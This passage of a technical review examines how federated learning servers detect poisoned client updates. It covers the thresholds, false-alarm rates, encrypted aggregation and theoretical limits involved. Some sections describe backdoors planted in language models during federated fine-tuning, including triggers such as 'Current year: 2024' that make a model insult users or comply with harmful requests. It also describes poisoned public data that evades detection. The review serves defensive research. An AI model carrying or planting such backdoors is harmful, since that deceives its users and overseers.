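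FedLNS can't simply replace Safe-FedLLM, because FedLNS clients send full-model updates. Clients that train only LoRA adapters leave the normalisation layers unchanged, so the server would receive a signature of zero from every client. To use FedLNS, these clients would have to train the normalisation layers too.

FedGraph works on adapters. It looks for backdoor clients by their relations with others, as FoolsGold does, but it uses those relations differently:

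1. The server links two clients if their adapter updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. For each client, it counts the links, measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and measures how close it is to everyone else.
3. It looks for a group of more than half the clients with similar values and rejects the clients outside it.

Chen and colleagues tested this with ten clients, four of them malicious. Half of each attacker's examples carried a trigger, and the attackers multiplied their updates by 1.2. In the main detection test, on LLaMA2-7B, the backdoor made the model answer triggered requests with insults. Averaged over five trigger designs, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME, an older defence that clusters updates by direction, flagged a larger share of honest updates (49.5%) than of malicious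 ones (19% when calculated from the individual results, although the paper prints an average of 15.9%).

The attack success rate fell to zero for all five designs, from between 44% and 92% under plain averaging. Some other backdoors partly survived, including one that made the same model comply with harmful requests, which still worked on 21% of triggered requests.

Chen and colleagues explain the results by saying that attackers share a goal, so their updates are alike, while honest updates differ. Their examples only partly support this. In one, the four attackers had links to one another, meaning their updates had similarities above 0.8, and the six honest clients had none. In the other, all six honest clients were also linked to one another. The server could still separate the groups because each honest client had five links and each attacker had three. That difference comes from the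 group sizes, so with six attackers and four honest clients, the attackers would have more links. FedGraph would also struggle to detect a lone attacker when honest clients have no links, because the attacker would have none either.

Heterogeneous data made detection somewhat harder. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the average detection rate was 85% and the false alarm rate was 5%. For the trigger "Current year: 2024", the rates were 56% and 15%. Chen and colleagues made the data heterogeneous by giving clients texts of different lengths. Clients whose texts differ in subject or language could differ more.

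### A little poison in many clients

In all of these tests, some clients are malicious and the rest have clean data. Zhao and colleagues studied a case in which every client trains honestly, but an outsider has planted examples containing a trigger in public data that the clients use. With 10% of the data poisoned and spread over all ten clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5% across two language models and two question-answering datasets. The trigger could be a meaningless string or an ordinary word such as "Firstly". The success rate stayed near 95% when 6% or more of the data was poisoned.

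The mixture formula shows why no client stands out. A poisoned share of 0.02 was enough for a working backdoor, and at that share the mixed gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the clean gradient even when the trigger gradient is seven times as long as the clean one. Honest clients differ from one another by far more than that. If every client has the same poisoned share, the server also has no clean client for comparison, and the average or median it uses as a reference contains the backdoor too.

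The backdoor still survives averaging because the clients' trigger gradients point in much the same direction, so averaging preserves what they share while partly cancelling their differences. In the earlier dilution example, ten clients that each raise the weight by 0.15 would move the shared model as far as one client that raises it by 1.5.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed, which clusters updates after a frequency analysis, kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed once most clients did. With FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before taking a median, the success rate rose even when affected clients were a minority. The paper's conclusion that existing defences are ineffective against this threat is broader than these results.

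A classifier trained on outside examples would not depend on a clean majority. The spectral classifiers recognised adapters trained on data that was only 1% poisoned, so they might flag all ten clients, but neither group tested this combination. A flag would be evidence of poisoned data, not of misconduct by the client, because all ten clients followed the server's instructions.

### Gradient ascent on adapters

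None of these five studies tested gradient ascent. *Safe-FedLLM* used harmful answers, *FedLNS* used wrong words, and the other three used backdoors. The adapter of a client using gradient ascent therefore has to be predicted by calculation.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) notes that sign flipping preserves an update's size. For an adapter, this is only approximately true of the change in the model, which depends on the product of two matrices, *B* and *A*. Suppose for simplicity that these are single numbers, *B* = 3 and *A* = 2, and honest training raises them by 0.2 and 0.1. The product rises from 6 to 6.72, a change of 0.72. If the client reverses both changes, the product falls to 5.32, a change of −0.68.

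As with full-model updates, the spectral statistics would miss an exact reversal of the product's change. The Safe-FedLLM classifier's score could change sharply, because reversing *x* changes the sign of *a* · *x*. If *c* were zero, an honest update with a score of 0.1 would score 0.9 after reversal. The classifier might therefore flag the first steps of a gradient-ascent client, even though it was trained only on harmful answers. This is a guess, because the published results don't include the value of *c*.

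The wrong-word attack in FedLNS comes closest to gradient ascent because it also raises the loss on real text, but only up to a limit. A model trained on random words minimizes its training loss by giving every word the same probability, which produces a loss of 10.8 on real text with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Gradient ascent can raise the loss further by making the correct word less likely than a random one.

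## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Most of the measurements so far give each client a score, and the server must decide which scores are too far from normal. Because honest updates shrink during training, many methods calculate a new threshold in every round from that round's scores, so the attackers' scores affect it too.

### A cut-off based on the median

With only ten clients, a rule that flags updates more than three standard deviations longer than the mean cannot flag any update, because none of ten numbers can be that far above their mean. Suppose the lengths are 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 9.0. The mean is 2.68 and the standard deviation 2.12, so the limit is 9.04 and the longest update passes. Making that update longer also raises the limit, so the rule would miss the attacker even if its update had length 9,000.

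The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this problem:

1. The median length, halfway between the fifth and sixth, is 2.0.
2. The distances from the median are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 7.0.
3. The median of these distances, 0.25, is the MAD.

$$\text{limit} = \text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD} = 2.0 + 3 \times 0.371 = 3.11$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the numbers follow a bell curve. Only the longest update exceeds the limit of 3.11, and making that update longer would not change the limit.

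If the clients with lengths 1.6, 1.7 and 2.4 also sent updates of length 9.0, the limit would rise to 3.76 and the server would still flag all four malicious clients. If the client with length 2.3 did the same, half of the updates would be malicious, the limit would rise to 20.9 and the server would flag no clients.

Malicious clients can also lower the limit by sending updates of typical length, which can cause false alarms among honest clients. Seven honest updates of lengths 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.7 give a limit of 3.33, and all seven pass. If three malicious clients add updates of length 2.0, the limit falls to 2.44 and the server flags the honest client at 2.7.

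The false alarm rate also depends on the multiplier. If honest clients' scores follow a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations above the median flags about 0.1% of them. AlignIns uses a cut-off of one standard deviation on either side, which would exclude 53% of honest clients if its two measures were independent. Subramanian and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 52% to 65% for AlignIns.

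### When attackers are rare

If one of 1,000 clients is an attacker, a test that detects every attacker and has a 5% false alarm rate will flag the attacker and about 50 of the 999 honest clients. Only about 2% of its flags will be correct.

| Attackers among 1,000 clients | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
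| 200 | 200 | 40 | 83% |

The test is equally good in every row. Shejwalkar's group considers one malicious client in 1,000 the highest realistic share for phones when the attacker controls only the data, while most experiments with detectors use shares between 10% and 40%. A detector that is usually right in such an experiment could be wrong about almost every client it flags in a phone network.

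If one client in 1,000 is an attacker, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a test's rate is that low takes about 3,000 honest updates without a false alarm. These updates should come from many different clients, because a client that passes the test once will probably pass again.

False alarms also add up over time. If each honest client had an independent 5% chance of being flagged in every round, 99% of them would be flagged at least once in 100 rounds, so a server that banned clients after one flag would lose almost all of its honest clients. Requiring three flags in a row would reduce the chance of a false ban to about one in 8,000 for any given three rounds, but only if false alarms occur independently from round to round.

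### Which honest clients a test flags

Heterogeneous data spread honest updates out, but a limit based on the MAD widens with them, so greater spread alone does not cause more false alarms. False alarms are more likely when most honest clients resemble one another and a few do not. If nine general hospitals and a children's hospital train together, the nine determine the median and the MAD, and the children's hospital may exceed the limit in every round.

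Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) found in *Curse or Redemption?* that backdoors became less successful and less predictable as clients' data differed more, even when half of each round's clients were malicious. Attackers who changed how they trained regained much of that success. The researchers also argued that an honest client with data from only a few classes overfits its model to them, so its update shows the same exaggerated features as a backdoored one.

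Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, tried to reduce the resulting false alarms by giving suspects a second hearing. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It finds the five layers in which clients' updates disagree most in direction and groups the clients by those layers. It trusts the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients.
2. It scores every client on a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages the scores over the rounds. It then removes outliers from the trusted group and clears some of the suspects, whose updates count at 0.7 of the normal weight.
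3. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and counts the result at 0.3 of the normal weight.

The main tests used four image datasets, three backdoor attacks and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, with four malicious clients out of 20. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, was the only other method that blocked every backdoor.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
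|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| FLAME | 99.8–100% | 31–32% | 83.3% | 56.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 98.8–100% | 1.1–9.1% | 87.7% | 66.7% |

False alarms reduce accuracy. FLAME excluded nearly a third of the honest clients and lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, where each client holds examples that few others have.

FLAME also keeps a group of more than half the clients, which means at least 11 of 20. If it keeps exactly 11 honest clients, it rejects five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. Its false alarm rate hardly changed from one dataset to another, which suggests that this rule, rather than differences in the data, caused most of the false alarms.

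FedSurrogate's first stage has the same minimum. If it trusts 11 clients, nine suspects remain, and the second stage can clear at most five of them because its limit never exceeds the median of the suspects' scores. The four left over match the number of attackers in the main tests. Without attackers, such a round would flag at least four of the 20 honest clients, a false alarm rate of at least 20%. The published rates all come from runs with attackers, so they do not rule this out.

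The second stage also caps its limit at a fixed value. Abacha and colleagues tried five caps on CIFAR-10, and the false alarm rate fell from 24.7% at a cap of 0.1 to 3.7% at 0.4, with detection still at 99.8%. A deployed server could not tune the cap this way because it doesn't know which clients are malicious. Abacha and colleagues also write that honest clients score high, but their printed rule clears clients with low scores, so anyone who reuses the cap should check whether high or low scores indicate honest clients.

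Against an attack concentrated on a few layers, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%. The method kept attack success below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but attack success rose to 15% when 40% were malicious and 75% when 45% were.

### Combining several tests

A server can lower false alarms by requiring tests to agree. Suppose three independent tests each detect 90% of attackers and flag 5% of honest clients:

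| The server flags a client if | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags it | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two tests flag it | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three tests flag it | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Real tests are not independent, so requiring two out of three is not as good a compromise as it looks. Unusual data alone may cause an honest client's update to be too long, point in an odd direction and change the wrong layers.

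FedMAST votes in this way. The server measures 22 features of each update, in five families: its size, its direction, how the change is divided among the layers, its spectral shape and how well the layers agree with those of other clients. It expresses each feature as a number of scaled MADs from the round's median and calculates three scores:

- **Round score.** The server averages the two most unusual features in each family and takes the highest average.
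- **Pair score.** It looks at four pairs of features that should fit together in an honest update, such as the update's agreement with the average direction and the spectral entropy of its last layer. If the two features are *a* and *b* MADs from normal, the pair scores √(*a*² + *b*²), and the highest pair counts.
- **History score.** It compares the features with those of updates that it accepted in earlier rounds.

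Each of the three scores has its own limit, based on the median and the MAD, and the server flags a client that exceeds at least two of them. A separate test tracks each client's spectral measures across the rounds it joins and can flag the client on its own result. The three scores almost entirely missed one attack that the spectral measures exposed.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The six backdoor attacks they tried succeeded about 1.5% of the time on average against FedMAST, while each succeeded at least 85% of the time against the older defences they chose for comparison. FedMAST rejected every malicious update from four of the attacks and at least 92% from the other two. It increased running time by about 9%.

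Detection explains only part of this success. When FedMAST flags a whole round as suspicious, it takes the median of the accepted updates for each weight instead of their average, which limits the influence of any attacker it missed. It did so in 56% to 100% of the rounds with attackers, depending on the attack. The server also started with a record of 50 rounds without attackers, which a real server could not be sure of having. In a run without this record, attack success was about 20% in the first two rounds, and the server rejected all 98 malicious updates after that.

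The false alarm rate ranged from 4% to 24% across the six attacks. In further tests of the attack with the 24% rate, the group lowered the Dirichlet parameter to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rate was 24% to 29%. The choice of attack therefore affected the rate more than heterogeneity did within this range. This attack may cause more false alarms because it keeps its updates close to normal ones, and three such clients among ten can shrink the MAD, as in the example with seven honest lengths.

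False alarms were concentrated among a few honest clients. In the six main experiments, five clients received a third of all false alarms although they sent only 6.5% of the honest updates. The server rejected 69% of their updates, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In the tests with more heterogeneous data, the rate for the five worst-affected clients was between 82% and 93%. Requiring three flags in a row would not protect such clients, because at a rate of 69%, three consecutive updates would all be flagged about a third of the time even if the flags were independent.

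It is unclear what made these clients unusual. In the run with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the five clients rejected most often had an ordinary mix of classes, with 43% of their examples in the largest class compared with 46% for all clients. Honest clients also trained for one to three passes at different learning rates. If some clients kept extreme settings from round to round, those settings could have made them stand out as much as their data did. The server would not have noticed a problem from the model's accuracy, which fell by only half a percentage point.

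### A lighter design

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) proposes a test for servers with little computing power. The test needs no history and doesn't compare pairs of clients. The server reduces each update to a short list of statistics, including its length, each layer's share of that length, the proportion of entries near zero and how much the largest entries dominate. It then measures each list's distance from the median list and applies a cut-off based on the MAD.

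As printed, the formula combines the statistics without rescaling them. One of them is the sum of the absolute changes to all weights. For an update of length 2 in the digit network, which has 1.66 million weights, this sum would be about 2,000 if the changes followed a bell curve. Most of the other statistics would be below 1 or not much above it, so the distance would depend almost entirely on the sum, which is another measure of the update's size.

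Mahdavi and colleagues report a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of about 0.80 against sign flipping with 20% malicious clients. If the test caught all ten attackers among 50 clients, it also flagged about 6% of the honest clients. At the same rates, a test of 1,000 clients with one attacker would raise about 62 false alarms, and its precision would be below 2%.

The reported precision is also suspiciously stable. It stayed between 0.798 and 0.801 when the group raised the threshold multiplier from 2.5 to 10 and the number of clients from 50 to 150. A test that flagged nobody would classify exactly 80% of clients correctly in this setting, so the reported number may be overall accuracy instead of precision. This is more likely because flipping an update's sign without enlarging it leaves nearly all the statistics unchanged. The group says it has yet to test backdoor attacks.

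### How results change with the attack and the data

A detection rate applies to a particular attack at a particular strength. Li and Dai (*BackdoorIndicator*, 2024) tested FLAME on very heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, with ten of 100 clients per round and one attacker, and varied only how strongly the attacker trained.

| Strength of the poisoned training | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Backdoor success |
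|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0% | 44.2% | 83.0% |
| Second | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| Third | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| Strongest | 100% | 33.6% | 13.0% |

The weaker attacks still planted working backdoors. FLAME would have looked like a perfect detector in a study that used only the strongest attack, and useless in one that used only the weakest. The false alarm rates again match the rule that FLAME must keep more than half of the clients. If it keeps six of ten clients, including the attacker, it rejects four of the nine honest clients, or 44%. If it rejects the attacker, it also rejects three honest clients, or 33%.

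Li and Dai proposed a test in which the server trains the shared model, before each round, to give certain labels to unrelated images. Honest training tends to erase this behaviour, while training a backdoor with the same target label helps to preserve it. The server therefore treats a client as suspicious if its model still shows the behaviour, and doesn't need to compare updates.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared 13 defences under the same conditions, but in a system without a central server. Each of 20 clients exchanged models with ten neighbours and applied the defence to the models it received. Three clients were malicious, and a quarter of their data was poisoned. The next table averages the results over three backdoor attacks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. Each result is the highest attack success rate on any honest client's model,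 and rank 1 is the best of the 13 defences.

| Defence | Even data | Rank | Heterogeneous data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFL-Dual | 24% | 1 | 57% | 8 |
| Multi-Krum | 24% | 2 | 71% | 12 |
| MMAD | 24% | 3 | 67% | 11 |
| FLAME | 28% | 4 | 44% | 4 |
| ABALANCE | 29% | 5 | 40% | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 50% | 11 | 51% | 7 |

The three best defences on even data all rely on honest updates being close together, and their performance fell the most when the data became heterogeneous. On traffic signs, Multi-Krum held every attack to 6% or less with even data, but every attack exceeded 77% with heterogeneous data. Norm clipping's performance hardly changed because it doesn't try to tell clients apart.

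The dataset affected the results as much as the defence did. IBA, the strongest of the three attacks, beat all 13 defences on CIFAR-10, with success rates of at least 68% even when the data was evenly divided. On traffic signs, six defences kept its success rate to 10% or less when the data was evenly divided, but only three kept it below 50% when the data was unevenly divided.

ABALANCE is the group's adaptation of an earlier method. A client rejects neighbours whose models are further from its own than the median distance plus one median absolute deviation (MAD), and this limit can only tighten from round to round. By definition, half the distances lie within one MAD of the median. If the distances are spread evenly on both sides of the median, a quarter exceed the limit even when every neighbour is honest.

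These results probably underestimate how well the defences can work on a server, which receives every client's update. Bouchiha and colleagues ran the same attack on motion-sensor data with and without a server. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a third method, SPP, kept the attack's success rate to about 16% to 21%. Without one, all three did worse, and under SPP the attack succeeded almost every time.

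### Making honest updates more alike

The server can change how clients train so that honest updates are more similar, instead of improving the test. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that each honest client minimises. For every training example, the client compares the features extracted by the model it is training, the shared model and its own model from the previous round. The term is smaller when the features from the model in training are close to the shared model's, in direction and size, and far from those of the client's previous model.

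This should make attackers easier to detect. If the cosine similarity between honest updates rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap in similarity between an honest client and one that reverses its update grows from 0.2 to 0.6. Malicious clients can leave the term out, but then their updates do not move closer to the honest group.

The server then filters and clips updates much as AlignIns does, but it compares each update's direction with the other updates rather than with the model's weights, and it includes signs from the last three rounds. The cut-off is one standard deviation, so false alarms do not become less frequent when honest updates are more similar. The standard deviation shrinks along with the differences, and about the same share of honest clients still falls outside the cut-off.

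In the tests, all 20 clients took part in every round, and their data were mildly uneven (Dirichlet parameter 1.0). On clothing photographs with 30% malicious clients, attack success was about 3%, no better than under Multi-Krum or AlignIns. The defense did better than both when half of the clients were malicious. With an ordinary trigger, attack success was 4.2%, compared with 10.5% under Multi-Krum and 8.4% under AlignIns. The paper's robustness proof covers only cases where fewer than a third of clients are malicious, so only the experiments support the result at one half. Zhang and colleagues measured attack success in the round with the best accuracy and did not measure how many honest clients the server rejected.

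The extra term also holds clients with unusual data closer to the shared model, so the model may learn less from them. If the shared model already contains a backdoor, the term may make it harder for honest clients to train the backdoor away.

### Removing, shrinking or replacing a suspect update

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the server does with the flagged update. In the earlier dilution example, plain averaging lets one attacker among ten clients raise a backdoor weight by 0.15 per round. If the server removes the attacker's update, the backdoor weight doesn't change. If the server gives the update 0.3 of its normal weight in the average, the backdoor weight rises by 0.048 per round, and the attacker needs 31 rounds instead of ten to raise it to 1.5.

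If an honest suspect is the only client with examples of a rare disease, removing it deletes those examples from training, while a weight of 0.3 reduces its share of the average from 10% to 3.2%. The lower weight therefore keeps about a third of the client's effect, whether helpful or harmful. This is a good tradeoff when 50 of 51 suspects are honest, but it only delays an attacker that takes part in every round. The server should clip the update before lowering its weight, because an attacker can otherwise cancel the lower weight by enlarging its update.

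FedSurrogate replaces the five most disputed layers of a suspected client's update with those of a similar trusted client and keeps the rest, which is meant to preserve the harmless part. The resulting update is included at reduced weight, so an honest suspect still contributes something, but the trusted client's five layers count 1.3 times in total. If a backdoor lies partly outside the replaced layers, some of it still gets through at the reduced weight. In tests on CIFAR-10, clearing wrongly suspected clients improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, more than any other part of the method, including replacement.

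FedMAST adjusts its response to the strength of the evidence. If too few clients remain after the vote, the server readmits the least suspicious of those it flagged until it has five. It does not readmit a client that failed the spectral test, or one that exceeded all three limits, at least one of them twofold. Readmission doesn't help the honest clients that FedMAST rejects in most rounds. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the test separately for each client, but a client that has attacked from the beginning would then get a limit fitted to its attack.

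## What inspecting updates cannot establish

No detector described so far catches every backdoor, and three theoretical results from Wang and colleagues suggest that none can be guaranteed to. All three results concern a finished model, not the updates that produced it.

### Why rare-input backdoors exist

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Wang's group proved that if such alterations exist for a set of rare inputs, changing the weights of one layer can make the model misclassify the unaltered inputs without changing its output on a given set of ordinary inputs.

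A layer multiplies its weights by the features it receives. Suppose an ordinary photograph has the features (1, 0), a rare one has (1, 0.5), and the rare one's score must fall by 2 to change its label. Lowering the second weight by 4 does this without changing the ordinary photograph's score, because that photograph's second feature is zero. If the rare photograph had the features (1, 0.1), the second weight would have to fall by 20. Inputs with more unusual features therefore need a smaller weight change, which is one reason they suit an attacker.

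With more inputs, each one adds an equation that the change Δ must satisfy. The equations have a solution if no input's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others', and the smallest solution obeys:

$$\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

Here ε limits the size of the adversarial alterations, *m* is the number of rare inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of feature vectors. ρ is near zero when the vectors are nearly linearly dependent. The proof covers fully connected networks whose weight matrices have a norm of at most 1.

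The condition on the feature vectors is restrictive because a layer with 512 inputs can have at most 512 independent feature vectors. The final layer of the network that the group attacked on CIFAR-10 has 512 inputs, so the theorem could cover at most 512 of the 50,000 training photographs, ordinary and rare together. Real backdoors can exist even when these conditions are far from met, because an attacker needs to preserve only most of the ordinary labels, not every output exactly.

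Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which was an open problem when they wrote. This follows if a defence must ensure that no nearby set of weights contains a backdoor. But a server only has to stop malicious clients from moving the model to weights that do. The theorem doesn't cover whether these clients could do so through averaging, or what their updates would look like.

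### Why detection is hard in the worst case

Wang's group proved that checking whether a finished model ever gives a wrong output is NP-hard, even when the server has a function that gives the correct output for every possible input. A method that always did this quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The group showed how to turn any such list into a network that outputs 1 if all the conditions are satisfied and 0 otherwise. The network counts the satisfied conditions, subtracts one less than the total number of conditions, and replaces any negative result with 0. With three conditions, it subtracts 2, so it outputs 1 only when all three are satisfied. Checking whether this network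 ever differs from one that always outputs 0 is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

The proof rules out a fast method that works on every network, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. It doesn't show that networks produced by federated training are hard to check. It also defines a backdoor as any difference from the correct output. A model with 85% accuracy mislabels 15% of test photographs, so a server would find such a difference almost at once without learning whether anyone had attacked the model.

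The group's other hardness result concerns searches that follow gradients. They construct two networks whose outputs and gradients are zero except in a region that random inputs almost never reach, so a search that starts outside the region has no gradient to follow. The printed proof mistakenly defines the region to include every input whose entries average at least 1/2, which covers half of all random inputs. Raising the threshold to 3/4 fixes the proof. With 100 entries, fewer than four random inputs in a million would then fall in the region. But each network in the proof has a single neuron, so anyone who read its weights could find the region immediately.

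Some of the attacks Wang and colleagues tried were easier to stop than these results suggest. When attackers only trained on mislabelled rare photographs, Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the CIFAR-10 backdoor, which the paper lists as a weakness of the attack. On tweets, Krum stopped the same kind of attack but Multi-Krum did not. Attackers who know about a test can reduce the trace it measures, and in the experiments such attackers got past every defence. The study tested only a few defences, all from 2019 or earlier, and left open whether a better one exists.

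### Large and small deviations

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of why informed attackers succeed. It describes an attack by its deviation δ, the expected distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust aggregation work against large deviations, which make an update an outlier or exceed the limit on its influence. These defenses let small deviations through, because a server that accepted no deviation would learn nothing from honest clients.

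The server can erase a weakly planted backdoor by training the combined model further on a small clean dataset. Erasing a strongly planted one requires larger changes to the model, which may destroy its accuracy before they remove the backdoor.

Suppose a filter stops every attack whose update deviates from honest ones by more than 2, and a removal method erases every backdoor whose update deviates by less than 1. An attack with a deviation of 1.5 survives both. If the removal method worked for deviations up to 3, no attack would survive. Combining two filters would not achieve this, because both miss small deviations. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some filter and some removal method together stop every attack.

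The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attackers knew the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending their own. The server had 2,000 clean photographs, 4% of the training data, to use for removal. A defence counted as broken once the attack success rate exceeded 50%.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed with removal added | Attack success with removal | Accuracy with removal |
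|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates closest to the others on three distance measures. Median of means splits clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the median of those averages. Removing updates, with no other defense, failed against one malicious client.

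The three combinations that resisted the attack all choose which updates to keep, while those that failed only limit each update's influence. An attack success rate of 35.5% is still only partial protection, since the backdoor worked on more than a third of triggered images. Accuracy was also five to ten percentage points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached with eight attackers. The same three combinations resisted the attack on heterogeneous data, with attack success between 13% and 38%.

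These results support the conjecture but don't prove it. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the combination, but they did not show that their attacks were the best possible. They also designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven, leaving out the one on AlignIns. A single distance also describes an attack crudely, because a backdoor can depend on a few weights that hardly affect the distance. Removal may work less well on rare-input backdoors, since 2,000 clean photographs would probably include few of the rare inputs.

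Removing a backdoor can make the model safer, but the server still cannot tell from the removal which clients planted it and which trained honestly.

### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal private data, sometimes enough for an attacker to reconstruct training examples. Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel in the sum. If one client's update is 3 and another's is 5, and they agree on 100, the first sends 103 and the second sends −95. The server gets the correct total of 8 but can't work out either client's update from its message.

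This removes the evidence that nearly all the tests in the earlier sections need. In the example with nine honest clients and one enlarged backdoor update, the server would receive only the sum, (57, 76, 15). Ten clients that each sent (5.7, 7.6, 1.5) would produce the same sum, so the server could not tell that one update was ten times as long as the others.

### Distances and cosines on encrypted updates

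Homomorphic encryption offers a way to keep some of the tests, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, use it to run existing robust aggregation rules on two or more servers. With Krum, a round goes as follows:

1. The servers jointly create an encryption key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decryption requires every server to cooperate.
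2. They jointly create a random multiplier *r* that none of them knows.
3. Each client splits its update into one part per server, encrypts each part multiplied by *r* and sends it. The client also publishes a commitment to each number in its update, a value that prevents it from changing the number later.
4. For every pair of clients, the servers subtract one encrypted update from the other, square the differences and decrypt the results together.
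5. Each server checks the others' results against the commitments and stops cooperating if they don't match.
6. The servers add up the squared differences and apply Krum as usual.

Suppose the honest update is (3, 4, 0), the backdoored update is (3, 4, 1.5) and the ascent update is (−3, −4, 0). The squared distance from the honest update is 2.25 for the backdoored update and 100 for the ascent update. If *r* is 7, both are multiplied by *r*², or 49, so the values visible to the servers are 110.25 and 4,900. Krum uses only the order of the sums of squared distances, which the multiplier doesn't change.

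The scheme can also compare each update with one the servers compute by training on clean data, as FLTrust does. The servers multiply the two updates entry by entry, decrypt the products and add them up. The printed formula for the trust score does not divide by the length of the client's update, so a client that enlarged its update tenfold would get ten times the score. FLTrust is meant to ignore length, so a server should include that division.

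Privacy requires at least one server to be honest, since all of them together could decrypt everything. The decrypted results also reveal the approximate direction of a client's update. If the servers' own update is (1, 2, 2), the decrypted products for the honest client are 21, 56 and 0. Dividing by the known entries gives (21, 28, 0), which has the same direction as the client's update. The scheme adds random numbers to such results, but these must be too small to change the order of the results, so the direction remains approximately visible.

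The amount of communication depends on the aggregation rule. With two servers and a model of 100,000 weights, Krum required 3.2 gigabytes for 50 clients, 13.0 for 100 and 26.2 for 200. The last figure looks too low. Krum compares every pair of clients, and 200 clients form about four times as many pairs as 100, which would suggest about 52 gigabytes. FLTrust required only 0.5 gigabytes for 200 clients because it compares each client's update only with the servers' update.

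Kasyap and colleagues report that accuracy stayed high with up to 40% malicious clients, including under a backdoor attack. They did not report attack success rates, and a successful backdoor hardly lowers accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the encrypted rules blocked the backdoor.

### What a proof of correct computation covers

The checks in this scheme show that the servers applied the rule correctly to the numbers the clients committed to, but not how the clients produced those numbers. A client can run gradient ascent, commit to the resulting update and encrypt it, and every check will succeed.

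Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, address a different concern, that the server itself may cheat. Their server sees every update and publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which let others verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. The proofs show that the server correctly computed the cosine similarity between each update and the sum of all updates, excluded clients below a threshold, and averaged the remaining updates.

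A correct exclusion in this sense can still be a false alarm. Like MUD-HoG, the basic method always splits the clients into two groups. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of the honest clients, and offer an optional check for whether two groups exist. Without that check, the server could exclude honest clients and still prove that the exclusion was correct. The proofs also conceal which clients were excluded, so that attackers get no feedback. An honest client would therefore not learn that it had been rejected and could not object.

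A stronger proof might show that a client ran the prescribed training program on data it had committed to. This would rule out gradient ascent, sign flipping and enlarged updates, but not label flipping or a backdoor planted through poisoned data, since neither requires changing the program.

### From an unusual update to intent

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens to honest clients with rare data. They gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, while the attacker had photographs of Southwest planes labelled as trucks. Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. In another test, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled. Krum blocked the backdoor but also rejected this client, and the shared model then classified WOW planes poorly.

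The honest updates really are unusual, so measuring them more precisely would not solve this problem. The server needs another kind of evidence to distinguish them from malicious ones.

| What the server observes | Possible innocent cause | Possible attack | Evidence that could help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long update against the majority | Rare data, or ascent to remove a client's data on request | Gradient ascent or sign flipping | Log of removal requests; accuracy on trusted examples of the client's kind of data |
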